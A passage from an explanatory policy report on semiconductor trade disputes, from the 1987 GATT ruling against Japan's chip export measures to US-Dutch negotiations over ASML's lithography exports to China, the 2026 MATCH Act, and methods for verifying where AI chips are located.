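Article XI refers to "measures" and does not mention laws or regulations, so the panel concluded that a measure could break the rule whatever its legal status. An earlier GATT ruling had treated a minimum price for imports as a restriction, and the panel applied the same reasoning to exports. It also had a precedent from a dispute over farm products, in which Japan itself had argued that it did not matter whether government measures were mandatory if they were effective.

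But governments talk to companies all the time, and the panel did not want to treat every request as a trade barrier, so it set two conditions. There had to be reasonable grounds to believe that firms had "sufficient incentives or disincentives" to comply, and the restriction had to be "essentially dependent on Government action or intervention". A measure that met both conditions worked in the same way as a mandatory rule.

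The panel noted that by April 1987 every Japanese chipmaker knew that its government had promised the United States to stop low-priced exports, that Japan would suffer if it broke that promise, and that MITI had the data to identify any company that sold below cost. This gave firms good reason to comply, but some kept selling cheaply after the agreement took effect. The panel concluded that these incentives were not enough to secure compliance without further government action.

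The panel looked at what firms did when MITI put less pressure on them, to judge how much depended on the government. Between September 1986 and January 1987, firms kept producing and selling more than MITI later considered real demand. MITI then tightened its licensing and monitoring, repeated its requests and revised the forecasts it used to guide production. Exporters who failed to report their prices risked up to six months in prison. Japan had also told the panel that if firms ignored MITI's concern, "the whole dumping prevention mechanism would collapse". The panel took this as further confirmation that the government's role was essential.

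The panel found that these measures together amounted to a system of export control that broke Article XI. It considered the lack of a binding order a difference "in form rather than substance". The panel reached this conclusion without showing how far prices had risen or whether exports had fallen, although the United States had objected that Japanese chip exports had increased. Under this approach, a complainant does not have to separate the effect of government pressure from other influences on the market, a task that would have been nearly impossible in 1987.

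The licence delays were simpler to judge. An earlier panel had accepted that licences issued within five working days were automatic and so not a restriction, but Japan had taken up to three months to issue them.

### What the Community won and lost

The Community lost its claim that Japan was favouring American chips. The panel found nothing in the agreement or in MITI's guidance to Japanese buyers that gave preference to American products. Sales of other foreign chips in Japan had grown faster than American sales, and the United States was still keeping sanctions in place because it was disappointed with its own sales. The panel dismissed as conjecture the Community's argument that Japanese buyers would assume they were supposed to buy American.

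The side letter with the 20% target was still officially secret. Japan told the panel that it had never promised any country a market share, and the United States said there was no secret understanding on preferential access for American firms. The letter might not have changed the result, since it referred to foreign companies in general. Still, the Community had to argue about the deal's effects without being able to produce all its terms.

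The panel also declined to rule on whether an exporting country may act against dumping. It found that Article VI neither justified Japan's restrictions nor gave importing countries the sole right to act. It ruled only on what Japan had done, not on the agreement itself. Singapore called this unfortunate when the GATT Council adopted the panel's report on 4 May 1988, according to Raghavan's *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But* (1988). The United States, which had demanded the price controls, was not found to have broken any rule, and it was satisfied because it could say that the fault lay in Japan's methods.

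Japan now had to please two larger trading partners that read the ruling differently. In Reuters' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*, a MITI official admitted that officials were telling Washington the ruling ended all of Japan's measures, while telling the Community it ended only the particular combination of measures. "We try to expand our maneuverability, otherwise we will be squeezed," he said.

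In March 1989, ten months after the Council adopted the report, Japan announced changes to its monitoring of chip exports. MITI would collect prices only after chips had left the country, abolish the committee that produced the forecasts, and keep its requests to companies general and separate from export licensing (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*).

European chip buyers gained little from this because memory chips were by then scarce and expensive, and the Community soon set a price floor of its own. In January 1990 it ended its own dumping case by accepting promises from Japanese DRAM makers (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 165/90*, 1990). Irwin describes the arrangement as one that set minimum prices for sales in Europe. A similar deal on EPROMs followed in March 1991. European chipmakers also wanted their own version of the market-share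 target, and in 1992 their association demanded 5% of the Japanese market, where they had less than 1%.

The case restored the Community's right to decide for itself whether chips sold in Europe were too cheap, but it did not settle whose interests the Community would serve with that right. The Community used it to protect its chipmakers, which meant higher prices for the companies that bought chips.

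### South Korea's entry into memory chips

South Korean companies responded to the shortage by supplying chips, which they could do because they had started well before the agreement. Kim (1996), in *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*, dates the decisive step to February 1983, when Samsung's chairman, Lee Byung-chul, committed the group to memory chips. Samsung chose DRAM because the market was large, the design was relatively simple and Japanese firms had already shown that latecomers could catch up. It bought technology from Micron and had a working 64K DRAM by November 1983.

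Samsung entered the chip industry in 1983, shortly before prices collapsed. Kim reports that the price of a 64K DRAM fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later. By the end of 1986 Samsung had lost about 200 billion won ($250 million) on chips. It kept building factories because other parts of the group, especially consumer electronics and telecommunications, covered the losses. Hyundai, which also entered the industry in 1983, survived the same way.

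The DRAM shortage of the late 1980s rescued Samsung and Hyundai. Samsung recovered five years of investment in about one year, and Hyundai's chip business made its first profit in 1988. Goldstar, the third large Korean electronics group, moved into DRAM only in 1989, after seeing how well Samsung had done.

Samsung's share of the world memory-chip market rose from almost nothing in 1984 to 1.4% in 1986 and 5.6% in 1988. In DRAM, South Korea's share rose from 3% in 1987 to nearly 19% in 1991, while Japan's fell from nearly 80% to 57%, according to market research figures in the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*.

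The agreement probably did not create the Korean memory industry, but it helped to end the industry's losses before they became unbearable. Samsung and Hyundai had entered the business three years before the agreement, so it cannot explain their entry. It does not explain their later growth either, since Samsung's share of the memory market kept growing after the American price floors ended and reached 10.2% in 1993. The agreement mattered most in 1987 and 1988, and even then it was only part of the reason for high prices, alongside surging demand. The timing was still valuable because, according to an account Kim cites, Samsung's finances had reached a very risky point before the boom arrived.

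The Korean government contributed late. Its first joint research project, on the 4-megabit DRAM, began in August 1986, and the government paid about $50 million of the $97 million cost. Kim thinks Samsung could have developed the chip without this money and that Hyundai and Goldstar benefited from it more than Samsung did. Officials had earlier persuaded Samsung to delay announcing its 256K DRAM by a year because they worried about provoking Washington.

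American companies were more welcoming to South Korean chipmakers. When the engineer Chin Dae-Je left IBM to work on Samsung's chips, IBM gave him a two-month bonus and, as he recalled, told him it wanted a strong competitor to break Japan's hold on memory. In 1988, about 70% of South Korea's chip exports were made for other companies to sell under their own brands.

As Korean chipmakers succeeded, they faced the same kind of trade disputes as the Japanese had. In April 1992 Micron filed a dumping complaint against Samsung, its former licensee, and the other two Korean firms. The Commerce Department provisionally set Samsung's dumping margin at 87%. South Korea offered to monitor its export prices and buy more American chips, much as Japan had done, but Micron opposed a settlement and Washington let the offer drop. After examining the companies' actual costs, the department cut Samsung's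 margin to 0.74%. The European Community pursued its own case and accepted undertakings from the three Korean firms in March 1993.

Very few countries could have followed South Korea's example. Doing so required companies that could absorb losses of hundreds of millions of dollars for several years and that were already building factories before anyone knew there would be a shortage. A complaint to GATT was the more realistic choice for Singapore, Hong Kong and Brazil.

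### Whether the legal route still exists

The complaint succeeded partly because Article XI was broad and Japan had documented its own pressure on companies. But it also needed Japan's cooperation, because GATT rules at the time let any member block a panel's report, including the country that had lost. Japan accepted the report, although it disputed parts of the reasoning. By contrast, at the same meeting where Japan announced its changes, the United States continued to block a report against an American law on imports that infringe patents.

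The size of the complainant mattered too. At the May 1988 meeting, Mexico and Nigeria observed that developing countries could not make much use of trade retaliation even after winning a dispute. Japan had good reason to care about the Community's market. Hong Kong or Singapore probably could not have got as far alone.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT system in 1995, took away the losing country's power to veto a ruling. It adopts a panel's report unless every member objects or one of the parties appeals. Appeals go to a standing court called the Appellate Body, whose members the WTO appoints by consensus. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, and the court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Because the court now has no judges, a losing country can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

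The United States objects that the WTO has not addressed its concerns about how the system settles disputes. By February 2026 it had blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body 95 times, and the count has since reached 100, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. After losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits, the United States appealed to this same body, which cannot hear the appeal while the seats are empty (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). WTO members are discussing reform, but Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reports little sign of a deal.

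In 2020, other countries set up an interim substitute for the WTO's appeals body, whose members agree to send their appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) lists 62 members covering 60.4% of world trade, including the EU, Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom and China. The United States has not joined. If Japan restricted its chip exports again, the EU could probably still get a binding ruling, but if the EU won a panel ruling against the United States, it could wait indefinitely for an appeal to be heard.

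The other obstacle is the national security exception. Article XXI of the GATT lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, including in an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that this leaves the judgment entirely to the country concerned, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels may examine whether an emergency exists, and in 2022 other panels rejected the US security defence of its steel tariffs. The United States appealed the steel rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members.

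Japan already required licences for chip exports because of COCOM, an arrangement among Western allies to keep strategic technology from communist countries. When the European Community challenged Japan's licensing in 1987, it objected only to the delays caused by using the same licences to check prices, and deliberately left the security controls alone. Today's American controls on advanced chips have security as their only official basis, so a complainant would have to challenge the kind of control that the Community avoided.

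### The test and "voluntary" access to AI models

The United States has a formally voluntary framework under which AI developers give the government access to their most capable models before release. Other countries can use the panel's test to decide how seriously to take the word "voluntary".

Developers have incentives to comply. Since the order that cut off foreign access to Mythos, every American developer knows that the government can do more than make requests. The panel thought it important that Japanese firms knew about their government's commitments and that MITI could see what each firm was doing. Early access to models gives the US government similar knowledge of each developer's plans.

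It is harder to say whether the result depends on government action, because developers already let the UK's AI Security Institute test their models by agreement and often have commercial reasons to release them gradually. The panel answered this question by comparing firms' behavior before and after the pressure increased. For AI, the useful comparison would be between a developer's own release plans and what it did after hearing from officials. If it had planned to launch in Europe and Japan in May but waited until July because Washington asked, the delay would depend on government action, even without an order.

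Sharing a model with the government before release would probably not count as an export restriction, because foreign customers lose nothing, but a request to delay a foreign release or limit it to certain countries probably would. The panel's treatment of licence delays suggests that a long wait can be a restriction even if the government eventually approves every release.

This would be difficult to turn into a legal case. Article XI covers goods, and most foreign customers use frontier models as an online service, which falls under a separate WTO agreement with different obligations. The United States would also invoke national security, and it could appeal any ruling it lost. The test is more useful to a government negotiating for access. Such a government should ask for terms that cover informal requests to developers as well as formal orders, since an American promise not to ban exports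 would not cover the method Japan used in 1987. It should also keep a record of what officials and companies tell other audiences about those requests, since the Community's best evidence was a paper that Japan had written to impress the United States.

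## Whether controlling a scarce chip supply gives bargaining power

In 1986 Japan dominated a chip that was in oversupply and that its own companies could not afford to stop selling. The Dutch company ASML has a far stronger hold on its market, as the only maker of the EUV lithography machines that chipmakers need to mass-produce the most advanced processors. If any supply position gives a middle power influence over the United States, ASML's should. From 2022 to 2024, American and Dutch officials negotiated over ASML's sales to China, and a researcher later interviewed some of them about what decided the outcome.

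### Who holds which stage

Several other stages of chipmaking are nearly as concentrated as EUV lithography.

| Stage | Main suppliers | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | One maker, 100% |
| Immersion DUV lithography machines | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | ASML dominant, Nikon the only rival |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | One maker, 100% |
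| Tools that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Nearly all the tools used with EUV |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical | Japanese firms | Most of the supply |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | About half between them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | South Korean firms lead |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung; Intel (United States) | TSMC makes most of them |

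The lithography and mirror entries are based on *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a 2026 study by Dylan, a Harvard scholar who previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Immersion machines are the most advanced DUV equipment. They print through a thin layer of water using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. EUV machines can print finer patterns because their light has a shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres.

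Market share does not show how easily buyers can switch suppliers. Wafer buyers who lost one Japanese supplier could turn to others if those had spare capacity, but EUV buyers had no other supplier. Canon has invested for years in an alternative that stamps circuit patterns onto the wafer, but nobody has yet made stamps whose tiny features stay intact in use.

The difficulty of building EUV machines protects ASML as much as its patents do. Inside each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, so they emit EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must guide it through a vacuum with mirrors made of hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts. ASML engineers work beside the machines in customers' factories, and some of what they know about repairs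 comes only from experience.

### How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between the electronics company Philips and another Dutch firm, ASM International. The Dutch economics ministry helped set it up, and government subsidies paid for about half of its early research.

The US Department of Energy funded much of the early work on EUV until Congress cut the money in 1996. Intel then organised a consortium called EUV-LLC to keep the research going. In 1998 ASML and Zeiss started a European consortium, and the two groups merged a year later. Intel supported the merger because it wanted more potential suppliers of the machines.

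The leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group, already belonged to Intel's consortium. Nikon and Canon were the other obvious candidates, but tension between the United States and Japan still kept them out more than a decade after the chip agreement. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines. Two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, which had its own licence, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents. It then took tens of billions of dollars to develop a working machine.

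This history left the company dependent on the United States. It still makes EUV machines under the Department of Energy's licence. Its largest research site outside Europe is Silicon Valley Group's old campus in Connecticut. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, around a laser from the German firm Trumpf, and another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose. The machines also contain chips designed with American software. Under the foreign direct product rule, any of these links can bring a machine built in the Netherlands under US export controls.

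Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, reports that the European region provided less than 1% of ASML's revenue of more than €32 billion in 2025. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, it would therefore stop nearly all of the company's business.

### The talks over sales to China

The Dutch government first gave way to American pressure over EUV machines. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) reports that the government approved a licence in 2018 for ASML to sell them to China, and that American officials soon began lobbying against it. The licence expired in June 2019, before ASML had shipped any machines, and the government did not renew it.

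Dutch security concerns, as well as American pressure, helped keep the ban in place. In October 2020 the Dutch defence ministry advised against selling EUV machines to China, according to *Small state influence in high stakes games* (van Veen, 2024). The ministry warned that even two machines would help China build an independent chip industry and develop better navigation and target recognition for weapons. But in its analysis it also mentioned an urgent American appeal and called the United States the Netherlands' most important security partner.

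The Dutch also thought that giving up EUV sales would be enough. Van der Lugt told Innovation Origins that part of the understanding was that the Netherlands did not need to limit exports of older DUV machines, because those machines could not make the most advanced chips. Chinese manufacturers then came closer to making such chips than expected, by using immersion DUV machines to print fine patterns in many repeated steps, which is slow and expensive. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how they accept the delay and expense and produce small numbers of near-frontier chips without EUV.

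According to Dylan, the talks on immersion machines led to the following steps. "Overlay" measures how precisely a machine lines up one printed layer with the layer below, and a lower figure is better.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States controls exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asks allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises the issue with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister; later that month officials conclude an unpublished deal |
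| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's best immersion machines, with overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands issues licences that let ASML keep shipping those machines to China until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The United States claims authority over the next tier, with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, when Chinese buyers want it for advanced chips |
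| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of the best models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires its own licences for the second tier, so the American rule no longer applies |
| December 2024 | The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

The United States normally claims authority over a foreign product only if American content makes up at least 25% of it. In October 2023, it lowered that threshold to zero for these machines. Only four months earlier, the Dutch government had decided which machines were a security risk. Van der Lugt points out that the older machines it had not restricted were the ones that funded ASML's research.

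The January 2023 deal was as open to dispute as the 1986 deal between the United States and Japan. The governments did not publish the 2023 terms. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* noted that some Dutch changes might never become public, such as a switch from judging licence applications case by case to presuming they should be denied.

The two sides soon disagreed about what the Dutch had promised. ASML used its new licences to ship a reported 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of the company's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. A former US official told Dylan that the commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, raised the matter bluntly with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. The number of machines also surprised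 the Dutch government, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink too. The revocations of January 2024 followed, and the American interpretation of a private understanding had again prevailed.

### Whether the Dutch had leverage

Dutch ministers talked as if they had bargaining power. In November 2022 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Americans could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too". Van Veen shows that she and Rutte repeated this point in interviews over the following months. Rutte said he did not feel under pressure.

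Dylan tested the claim by interviewing senior former officials from both governments. He does not name them or say how many there were, so it is hard to know how widely their views were shared. The interviews support the conclusion that the Netherlands would not have restricted immersion machines on the same timetable without American pressure. One former US official said the Dutch acted because the United States was forcing them to. The controls went against the commercial interest of a company that spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

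There is still a reasonable case that the Dutch got something in return. The United States restricted its own companies first, in October 2022, at considerable cost to the American toolmaker Lam Research. Alan Estevez, the commerce official in charge of export controls, publicly called this "a down payment", and an interviewee described it as a bet that the Dutch would then agree quickly. The controls also addressed an old Dutch grievance, that American etching tools were helping Chinese firms manage without EUV. Van der Lugt gives the Dutch more credit, reporting that Washington at first left etching tools out and added them only after Dutch companies complained.

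The Dutch also gained time, because five months passed between the deal and the Dutch rules, and ASML could ship for several months after that. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which could tell China that it had no control over the decision.

Dylan rejects most of this. The United States would not have imposed the October 2022 controls unless it had expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking, so they were not mainly a concession to the Dutch. The two governments had agreed the timetable in January 2023, so the delay was not a sign of Dutch resistance. And the Dutch revoked the generous licences soon after American officials found out about them.

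The strongest evidence concerns what Washington could have done instead. Former US officials said they could easily have used the foreign direct product rule from the beginning, and one called it a "pistol on the table". In hindsight, many thought they should have acted sooner. When Dylan asked why they had waited, they mainly cited President Biden's commitment to alliances. Some had also worried that foreign firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of them said that fear of Dutch retaliation had played a role.

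This evidence is limited because the officials were looking back after the surge of shipments to China, which gave them a reason to regret their patience, and a former official may be reluctant to admit that a small ally's power worried anyone in Washington. The agreed timetable may also have been a concession that the Dutch bargained for. But it would be strange for several officials to forget a threat that had seriously worried them.

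The interviews suggest that the Dutch had some leverage, but that most of it did not come from ASML's monopoly. The Biden administration valued its allies' voluntary cooperation and would have lost some of it by coercing them. The Dutch also had a small group of officials who knew the technology well enough to argue over details. These advantages depend on who is in office in Washington. The worry about American parts is closer to what supporters of chokepoints have in mind, but it concerned a gradual loss of American influence over many foreign firms and had little to do with the Dutch withholding EUV machines.

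Having ASML may also have made it harder for the Netherlands to find allies. Van Veen argues that a unique company strengthens a small state's bargaining position but leaves it less able to act with others, because its neighbours do not face the same problem. Export control is a national power under EU law, and according to van der Lugt, the larger member states were more worried about American subsidies that threatened their car industries, and saw ASML as something to trade for relief. She also reports that the US government brought its support for Ukraine into the talks, which no Dutch government could ignore.

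### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it meets three conditions. It must control something that the leading power cannot easily replace. Losing access to it must hurt the leading power more than withholding it hurts the middle power. The middle power must also be able to withstand retaliation for as long as the dispute lasts. The leading power can retaliate in the same supply chain, for example by banning parts, or in another field such as finance or defence.

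A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how the conditions work together. Suppose that a small country supplies a machine that a large country needs, and threatens to stop selling it unless the large country gives it a say in how AI developers test their models. Stopping sales would cost the supplier $0.5 billion a month and the buyer $2 billion a month. The supplier's government will give in once its losses reach $10 billion, and the buyer's government once its losses reach $24 billion.

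| Hypothetical case | Supplier's monthly loss | Buyer's monthly loss | Who gives in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation, 18 months to replace the machine | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | Buyer, after 12 months |
| No retaliation, 3 months to replace the machine | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | Supplier gets nothing; buyer's losses stop at $6 billion |
| Buyer retaliates, 18 months to replace the machine | $3 billion | $2 billion | Supplier, after just over 3 months |
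| Buyer retaliates, but the supplier has six months of spare parts and partners withhold other goods | $1 billion for six months, then $3 billion | $5 billion | Buyer, after just under 5 months |

In the first case, the supplier wins because it could hold out for 20 months and the buyer for only 12. In the second, the buyer finds a replacement long before it reaches its limit, and the supplier permanently loses a customer. The third case is closest to ASML's position. The buyer blocks parts that the supplier needs for all its machines, wherever it sells them, and puts tariffs on the supplier's other exports. The supplier's monthly loss rises sixfold, and it has to give in while the buyer is still far from its limit.

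In the fourth case the supplier wins, but only because its partners also raise the buyer's losses. Six months of spare parts alone would let the supplier hold out for a little over seven months, still less than the buyer's 12. This assumes that the partners can bear retaliation against them.

How much loss each side will accept matters as much as how much it loses each month, and a large economy can usually accept more. In the 2020 figures that van Veen compares, the American economy was about 23 times the size of the Dutch one. If each country lost $3 billion a month, each month's loss would equal about 0.33% of yearly output for the Netherlands and about 0.014% for the United States.

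Governments can do this arithmetic before anyone stops a shipment, so a threat that would fail if carried out usually has no effect. A modest request has a better chance, since a buyer might accept a small change to avoid even three months of disruption. But the buyer would still have to believe that the supplier was prepared to lose $10 billion over it. One of Dylan's interviewees thought that using ASML as a weapon would require an appetite for risk that the Dutch had never shown.

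### Japan's controls on chemicals for South Korea

A supplier that uses its position as leverage gives its customers a reason to replace it. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work in wartime, Japan tightened export licensing for three materials that South Korea's chip and display makers needed: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (used for etching and cleaning) and a plastic film for screens.

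Japan's position fell well short of the first of Dylan's conditions, because South Korea could replace some of these materials. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, cites the case as a warning, since South Korea responded by building up domestic suppliers. Its purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell sharply within about a year, as Korean firms made more of it themselves and bought from elsewhere. Photoresist was much harder to replace, and Japan remained the main supplier.

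Japan also never cut off deliveries completely. It made exporters apply for permission for each shipment, which caused delay and worry, and it lifted the measures in 2023 as relations improved. The controls don't show what a full embargo on photoresist would have done, but they do show that even a mild restriction can prompt buyers to look for alternatives, and that the search goes fastest where the product is easiest to make. Each time a government uses its supply position in a small dispute, it therefore weakens that position for a later crisis.

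For EUV machines, the equivalent danger is that customers' governments would spend heavily to develop a rival. That would take many years, so the risk is less urgent for the Netherlands than it was for Japan, but American retaliation would come much sooner.

### The MATCH Act

The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would set a legal timetable for American pressure on allies. Members of both parties introduced versions in the House and Senate in April. The House text would give the US government 150 days to obtain matching controls from every ally that makes the relevant equipment, in practice mainly the Netherlands and Japan. If an ally did not act in time, the government would have to extend American controls to that ally's exports. It could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, only if the secretaries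 of defence and energy agreed. The law would expire after five years.

Much of the bill concerns equipment that the Dutch rules still allow ASML to sell. The talks of 2022 to 2024 focused on differences of fractions of a nanometre in overlay, but the House text covers every immersion machine, however precise. It would ban exports of these machines to all of China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. It would also cover foreign products with any controlled American content.

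The ban on servicing could matter even more. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. China already has hundreds of DUV machines, according to The Economist, and the bill would also restrict spare parts and software support for them. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk is less sure, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and would probably stay and find new employers, and local firms could supply some parts. It considers lithography machines the hardest to keep running without ASML.

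Supporters of the MATCH Act, including the senators behind it, argue that American companies have borne the cost of controls while allied firms took their customers (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) adds that Chinese chipmakers are upgrading old ASML machines to produce 7-nanometre chips, and warns of a danger to Dutch security as well. Sales figures give the supporters' argument some backing. According to Dylan, Chinese customers were buying 70% of ASML's immersion machines by 2024, which suggests that they were stocking up while they could.

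The pressure on ASML has also become more direct. Casteels recounts that in mid-2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company's executives that the US government believed an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied this, saying it had never sent an EUV system there and could account for every installed machine through remote monitoring.

The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. In late November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that it went "way too far" and that if it passed, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). According to *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency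 Xinhua, his first aim was to get the measure out of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year.

The Dutch also sought European support, which they had mostly lacked in 2023. Sjoerdsma raised the bill with other EU trade ministers, and the EU's trade commissioner objected to one ally imposing export controls on another. The Dutch parliament argued in a letter to Congress that the bill could damage the technological lead it aimed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

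On 8 December 2026 the MATCH Act was still not law, but it had moved closer. That morning, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the bill too broad and expected that it might slip into the next year. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that later that day a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included a version of the act, and that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who has supported the measure since April, said in the article that the new version was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies may currently sell to China.

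It is too early to credit Dutch diplomacy with the bill's softer text, since American senators also had objections. The Dutch campaign has so far relied on argument, allies and a request for lenient enforcement, not on withholding EUV machines from American customers, even though the bill threatens about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

Europe once forced Washington to retreat from this kind of rule. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and he withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would meet the same resistance. The pipeline mattered to Europe's energy supply, but the chip rules mainly threaten the income of particular companies. The Dutch and Japanese have also already accepted that American law can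 apply to some of their exports. A Dutch order to ignore the new law would be very hard for ASML to obey, because the United States could stop the light sources for its EUV machines from leaving San Diego.

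## Using a supply position to obtain safety conditions

Governments have used chip supplies to raise prices, open markets and slow a rival's military. No one in these disputes asked for an AI model to be tested before its release. It is harder to attach safety conditions to a sale than to set its price or restrict its destination, because the supplier and the AI developer are several sales apart. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes processors for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent them to developers. A government that wants safety in return for supply has to find a party it can legally bind and be able to check whether that party complied.

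### Licence terms on chipmaking tools

The Dutch or Japanese government could set conditions for the chipmakers that buy its companies' tools. Export licences often already depend on who will use a product and for what. A mild condition would require a chip factory to report how many AI processors it makes and for whom. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), already requires chip factories to report quarterly on some of their customers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). A stronger condition would let the factory supply only chip designers whose own customers accept outside safety tests.

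*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for finished chips. An international AI agency would certify countries' rules for frontier developers, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The scheme would begin with a register of chips and random audits. Belfield expects it to take years or decades and gives the United States the central role. A middle power would have to apply the idea one stage earlier, to the machines that make the chips.

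But a chipmaker keeps a lithography machine for many years, and after delivery the supplier controls only servicing, spare parts and future sales. The legal basis is also uncertain. EU countries can add their own export controls to protect public security or human rights, so the Dutch government would have to argue that untested frontier models threaten one of these.

### What checks on chips can show

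Most research on checking compliance aims to stop smuggling to China, which AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimated at tens of thousands of chips a year.

The cheapest way to check a chip's location is for a trusted "landmark" server in a known place to send the chip a message and time the reply. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip at most about 400 km away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested.

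Engineers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald call that prototype rudimentary. They put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested that the method could be ready in two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think it could be ready in about one. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the lobby that brought the 1985 case against Japan, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports them, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately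 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)), though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia has since announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software (Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026)). The basic version looks feasible, but nobody has shown that it would work at scale against a determined smuggler.

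| Check | What it can establish | State in 2026 | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | A chip is within a certain distance of a server | Prototype; Nvidia is developing a product | Fast private cables, captured servers |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | In use | Dummy servers, false labels |
| Live video tour | The same, at lower cost | Used in other fields | AI-generated video |
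| Random recall | A particular chip is near the inspector | Proposed | Copies, swapped serial numbers |
| Audit of cloud customers | How much computing power each customer received | Proposed | Splitting work among front companies |
| Secure processor inside the chip | Possibly what the chip is doing | Research; may need new chips | Tampering with the hardware |

Private cables defeat the delay test only if officials assume that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds. A stricter limit would prevent this but would also fail more compliant chips. The test also cannot detect chips in a warehouse or on a ship.

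Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with non-working replicas carrying real-looking serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

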